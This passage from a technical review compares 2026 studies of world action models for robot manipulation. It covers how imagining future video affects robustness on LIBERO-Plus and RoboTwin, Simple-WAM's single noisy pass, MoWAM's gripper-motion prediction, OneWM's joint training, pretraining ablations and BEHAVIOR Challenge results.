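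LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the light or rewording the instruction, and tests networks trained only on the original tasks. *Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network succeeds in 73.6% of these trials, compared with 49.1% for Fast-WAM. On the ordinary benchmarks the gap is small, at 99.0% against 97.6% on LIBERO and 92.6% against 91.9% on RoboTwin. Faster-WAM runs the video network once per decision, over the current picture and a set of slots for future frames that contain only random noise. The action network then reads the resulting features at 8 of its 30 layers.

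Faster-WAM also changes how the action network reads the video features, so the 24-point gap does not isolate the effect of imagination. (An unrelated 2026 paper, also called *Faster-WAM*, shrinks the action network to a single layer.) *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained two networks with the same video generator, data and training budget, and varied only whether the actions could read the future video. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the network with access to the future video succeeded in 97.75% of trials and the one without it in 96.85%, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results. The gap was much wider in harder tests. The last column of the table shows Simple-WAM, a design that needs less computation, which Zhou and colleagues developed from these results.

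| Test | Imagines the future | Does not imagine | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| 10 demonstrations per task, LIBERO | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| 10 demonstrations per task, RoboTwin | 35.0% | 4.8% | 37.2% |
| New tasks, no data, LIBERO | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions, LIBERO | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| New tasks, video without actions, RoboTwin | 47.3% | 4.8% | 44.5% |

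The tests on new tasks give the strongest evidence for imagination. For LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues withheld one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, trained action prediction on the other three, and repeated this for each group. In one condition, the video network also trained on recordings of the withheld tasks, without the robot's commands. The network that imagines can use these recordings because it forecasts how the new task should look, then infers the movements with skills learned on other tasks. In the other network, the recordings can affect the actions only by changing how the video network represents the current picture, which improved its results by less than four points.

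On a real two-armed robot, the networks again scored within 2.3 points of one another under familiar conditions. When the lighting, layout or background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded in 69.2% of trials and the network without imagination in 25.2%. On a new task that the networks had seen only in recordings without commands, Simple-WAM reached 87.8%, the network that fully imagines 68.9%, and the one without imagination 10.0%.

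The number of demonstrations matters as well as the change of scene. With about 550 per task on RoboTwin, Yuan and colleagues found no benefit from imagination, while with 10 per task Zhou and colleagues found a 30-point gap. All these networks use the same five-billion-parameter generator and no pretraining on other robot data. Zhou and colleagues say that larger networks, or ones with such pretraining, might behave differently.

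### How much of the future the network needs

Networks that imagine the future usually remove noise from the predicted video in ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped this process early in one such network, without retraining it. After one pass, it beat the network without imagination by 8 to 90 points on four tests of one LIBERO task group. The other nine passes changed the score by less than two points in either direction. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) points out that comparing separately trained policies cannot show that a policy's actions depend on the future it generates. Varying the number of passes within one trained network avoids that problem, at least for the question of how clean the future has to be.

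In that single pass the slots for future frames contain pure noise, so it may seem odd that they help. The flow-matching loss explains why they can. Let $o$ be the current picture, $\ell$ the instruction, $y$ the true future video, $\epsilon$ the noise and $\tau$ the noise level. The video network's noisy input and its target are

$$y_\tau = (1 - \tau)\,y + \tau\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{target: } \epsilon - y$$

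At $\tau = 1$ the input is $\epsilon$ alone, which contains no information about $y$. The output with the lowest expected squared error is then

$$\epsilon - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid o, \ell\,]$$

To produce this output, the network has to estimate the average future from the current picture and the instruction. The pass over noise is therefore already a forecast, and the action network reads the internal features that produce it. In the T-junction example, the average future was a grey wall that did not exist. In manipulation, however, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" rules out most alternatives, so the average is probably a blurred version of the right future.

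Simple-WAM makes this single pass the standard procedure. It also trains on pure noise in half of the video examples, because ordinary training rarely uses that noise level. Each decision takes 74.7 milliseconds, compared with 62.0 without imagination and 286.9 with all ten passes. Simple-WAM also beats the fully imagining network on altered scenes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar camera angles or backgrounds spoil generated video, and that leaving the future as noise avoids this problem.

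When Zhou and colleagues filled the future slots with zeros instead of noise, success on new tasks in one LIBERO group fell from 97.2% to 9.8%, and learned placeholder values did about as badly. They attribute this to the video generator's pretraining, which included noisy frames but never zeros or placeholders. The benefit of imagining the future thus depends partly on this pretraining.

### Predicting the gripper instead of the scene

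A video of the future contains much that an arm does not need, such as the texture of the table. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MoWAM*, keep the video loss during training but have the network predict only the gripper's motion when it acts. They track three points in each camera picture: the left fingertip $p_l$, the right fingertip $p_r$ and the palm $p_p$. From these they compute the gripper's centre $c$, its opening $s$ and the palm's offset $r$:

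$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_l + p_r), \qquad s = p_r - p_l, \qquad r = p_p - c$$

The network predicts how these quantities change at each step, along with the opening and the offset themselves. Suppose the fingertips are at pixels (100, 50) and (120, 50), then at (110, 50) and (120, 50). The centre has moved five pixels to the right and the opening has shrunk by ten, so the gripper is closing as it moves.

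This motion is self-motion in the strict sense, unlike the commands. Wang and colleagues compared both with the gripper's path in simulation. The predicted motion was off by 5.6 pixels on average, while a path calculated from the commands, assuming the arm carries out each one exactly, was off by 77.6 pixels. On altered scenes, the errors were 9.4 and 63.9 pixels. A calculation that included the arm's delays would be a fairer baseline, but the results still show how far the arm's movement can differ from its commands.

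On LIBERO-Plus, MoWAM succeeded in 81.4% of trials, compared with 70.4% for Fast-WAM and about 80% for the two versions that generate video. MoWAM took 294 milliseconds per decision, while those two versions took 766 and 995. Fast-WAM's 70.4% is far above the 49.1% that Zhao and colleagues measured and the 53.8% that Zhou and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues used a sample of 700 trials and gave each kind of change equal weight, but equal weights would close little of the gap with Zhou and colleagues' figure, raising it by only about a point. Scores on this benchmark are therefore comparable only within one study.

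For the ablations, Wang and colleagues trained on one LIBERO task group and tested on altered versions of the same tasks.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Video loss, and actions can read the predicted motion | 76.0% |
| Video loss, motion predicted but hidden from the actions | 70.9% |
| Video loss, no motion prediction | 65.7% |
| Motion prediction, video network frozen | 33.1% |

Predicting motion as an extra training task added about five percentage points, and conditioning the actions on that prediction added another five. This suggests that both help, but the evidence is thin. The percentages imply about 175 trials per version, so each gain amounts to nine trials, roughly the size of the standard error.

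The 33.1% may overstate how much more video training matters than motion. Wang and colleagues read it as support for video training, but they removed the video loss by freezing the video network, so the action error could not adapt the network to the robot's camera or scenes either. In Yuan and colleagues' version without the video loss, the action error could still adapt the network, and performance fell by four to eight points on the ordinary benchmarks. Much of the 43-point gap in MoWAM could therefore come from freezing the network rather than from the missing video loss.

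Predicted motion also lets the robot compare several plans with little computation. A separate scorer learned to rank demonstrated motions above distorted copies. A real arm picking up a banana succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with one candidate plan, 15 with four and 16 with eight. Across three real tasks with 20 trials each, MoWAM succeeded in 80% of trials and Fast-WAM in 45%.

### Whether each kind of training helps the other

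*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (October 2026) tests both whether predicting video improves actions and whether predicting actions improves video. Its model, OneWM, combines a video network and an action network built from the same Wan2.2 generator. To predict a future frame, OneWM can use earlier frames and the actions up to that moment. To predict an action, it can use the current image and earlier actions. "Causal" in the title refers to this time order, not to cause and effect.

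In 15% of the training examples, all the recorded actions are clean, so the network learns a forward model. In 60%, all the actions are noisy, so the network learns to generate them. In the remaining 25%, the opening actions are clean and the rest are noisy. The researchers compared this mixture with two networks that always train on noisy actions. One predicts video without access to the actions, and the other predicts it with access to the noisy actions.

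| Benchmark | Video cannot read actions | Video reads noisy actions | OneWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 92.5% | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 53.4% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| RoboCasa365 (mobile household tasks) | 28.3% | – | 36.7% |

All three networks learn to predict video, so the gains come from learning how specified actions change the scene. The benefit comes from training alone, since none of the networks generates video when it acts. On three real tasks with 15 trials each, OneWM also outperformed the network whose video prediction has no access to actions. Its scores are below Fast-WAM's 97.6% on ordinary LIBERO tasks but above the 49.7% the paper lists for Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus.

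To test whether learning actions also improves video prediction, the researchers trained the same architecture only to predict video from clean actions. Adding the action task lowered pixel error by roughly 11% to 13% on the three benchmarks. The gain was smaller on measures that compare the overall look of generated and real video, and one of these got slightly worse on LIBERO. The gain may also not carry over to planning, because the test clips came from runs of skilled policies, and Gaggar and colleagues found that low error on such runs can hide poor predictions for other actions. Earlier work also disagrees about whether learning actions improves video prediction. According to the paper, WorldVLA, which predicts images and actions in sequence, found that each task helped the other, while Cosmos 3, which lets information pass freely between video and actions, found that learning actions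 slightly reduced video quality.

The mixture of training examples affects the policy more than the video. When the share of all-noisy examples fell from 60% to 30%, success dropped from 95.0% to 87.8% on LIBERO and from 59.3% to 38.0% on LIBERO-Plus, while the video measures barely changed. The robot always starts from noisy actions when it acts, so a network rarely trained to do this does it badly, even if it predicts the results of given actions well.

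### What the pretrained network brings

World action models usually start from a network pretrained on huge amounts of web video. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the image-and-text pretraining of competing models, which teaches language and the meaning of objects but little about how scenes change. Fast-WAM scores 91.8% on RoboTwin, 12 points above $\pi_{0.5}$, but the two differ in pretraining, architecture and training loss, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting observations.

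Yuan and colleagues' ablation avoids part of this problem, because the version without the video loss starts from the same pretrained generator. But all four versions had learned to predict video before training on robot data, so the eight-point difference on RoboTwin measures the value of continuing to predict video on that data. A network that had never predicted video might gain more from the loss, or might have too little robot data to gain anything.

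Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, separated the pretrained network from the prediction target. They replaced video generation with a simpler task. While the network processes the current picture, a small extra part learns to predict features that a frozen encoder extracts from the future pictures. The researchers discard this part after training, so the robot never imagines anything. For networks built on Wan2.2, the results were:

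| Training target besides the actions | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Future video, by generation (Fast-WAM) | 97.0% | 55.3% |
| Features of the current picture | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Features of future pictures | 97.5% | 55.6% |
| Compressed future pictures | 98.2% | 64.5% |

Predicting features of the current picture was no better than having no extra target, so the gain requires a target that includes the future, not just any additional task. In a network built on an image editor, predicting current features did help, but less than predicting future ones. The score on altered scenes was 61.4% with no extra target, 69.7% with features of the current picture and 80.0% with features of the future one.

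On ordinary LIBERO tasks, pretraining had a larger effect than the future target, which added only two or three points. The Wan2.2 network reached about 97.5% when pretrained, but only 84.4% or 71.2%, depending on the target encoder, when trained from random weights. This is a harsh test of joint prediction from scratch, however, because a five-billion-parameter network can learn little from LIBERO's 2,000 demonstrations. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) reports a similar result for a compact video network, which reached only 69% and 68% on the clean and randomised versions of its tests when trained from random weights.

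Pretraining on video does not seem to be essential. A network built on Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model, reached 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus with the same kind of future target, slightly above the network built on the image editor. Yu, Li and colleagues caution that the networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Both also learned from enormous amounts of web data, so the comparison shows that joint prediction can work with different kinds of pretraining, but not that it works without any.

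Bai, Dai and colleagues (*Bridge-WA*, 2026) likewise improved three policies built on vision-language models by having them predict future features, which regions will change and in which direction those regions will move. The largest gain on LIBERO-Plus was 11.1 points. However, they also trained the policies on deliberately altered images, which should by itself help with altered scenes.

These results partly conflict with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a network has to model the future while it acts. Fast-WAM's LIBERO-Plus scores in the two studies are close (53.8% and 55.3%), so a rough comparison is reasonable. Yu, Li and colleagues raised theirs to 64.5% by changing only the training target, while full imagination raised Zhou and colleagues' to 67.7%. Better training can therefore recover much of the robustness that seemed to require imagination. No one has shown that it can replace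 imagination when a network learns a new task from video without actions, where Zhou and colleagues' gap was 64 points. Designers still disagree. *WAMotor* (2026) describes one group that skips predicting the future at test time and another that still predicts it, but with less computation.

Harder benchmarks leave more room for methods to differ, but the evidence from them is less controlled. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 simulated household tasks, with demonstrations that last almost six minutes on average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, a policy built on Cosmos 3, which generates future video and actions together. The policy completed 41.2% of the tasks in full and earned a partial-credit score of 0.615. The two best entries of 2025, both built on $\pi_{0.5}$, scored 0.260 and 0.251, but on a different set of 50 tasks.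 The 2026 entry also used a 16-billion-parameter network, a separate estimator of progress and specialised modules for skills such as picking and opening, and He, Ye and colleagues say that their comparisons do not isolate every component. They also cite a system in which the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controls the robot. It completed 37% of the same 100 tasks, with one trial each, and used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task.
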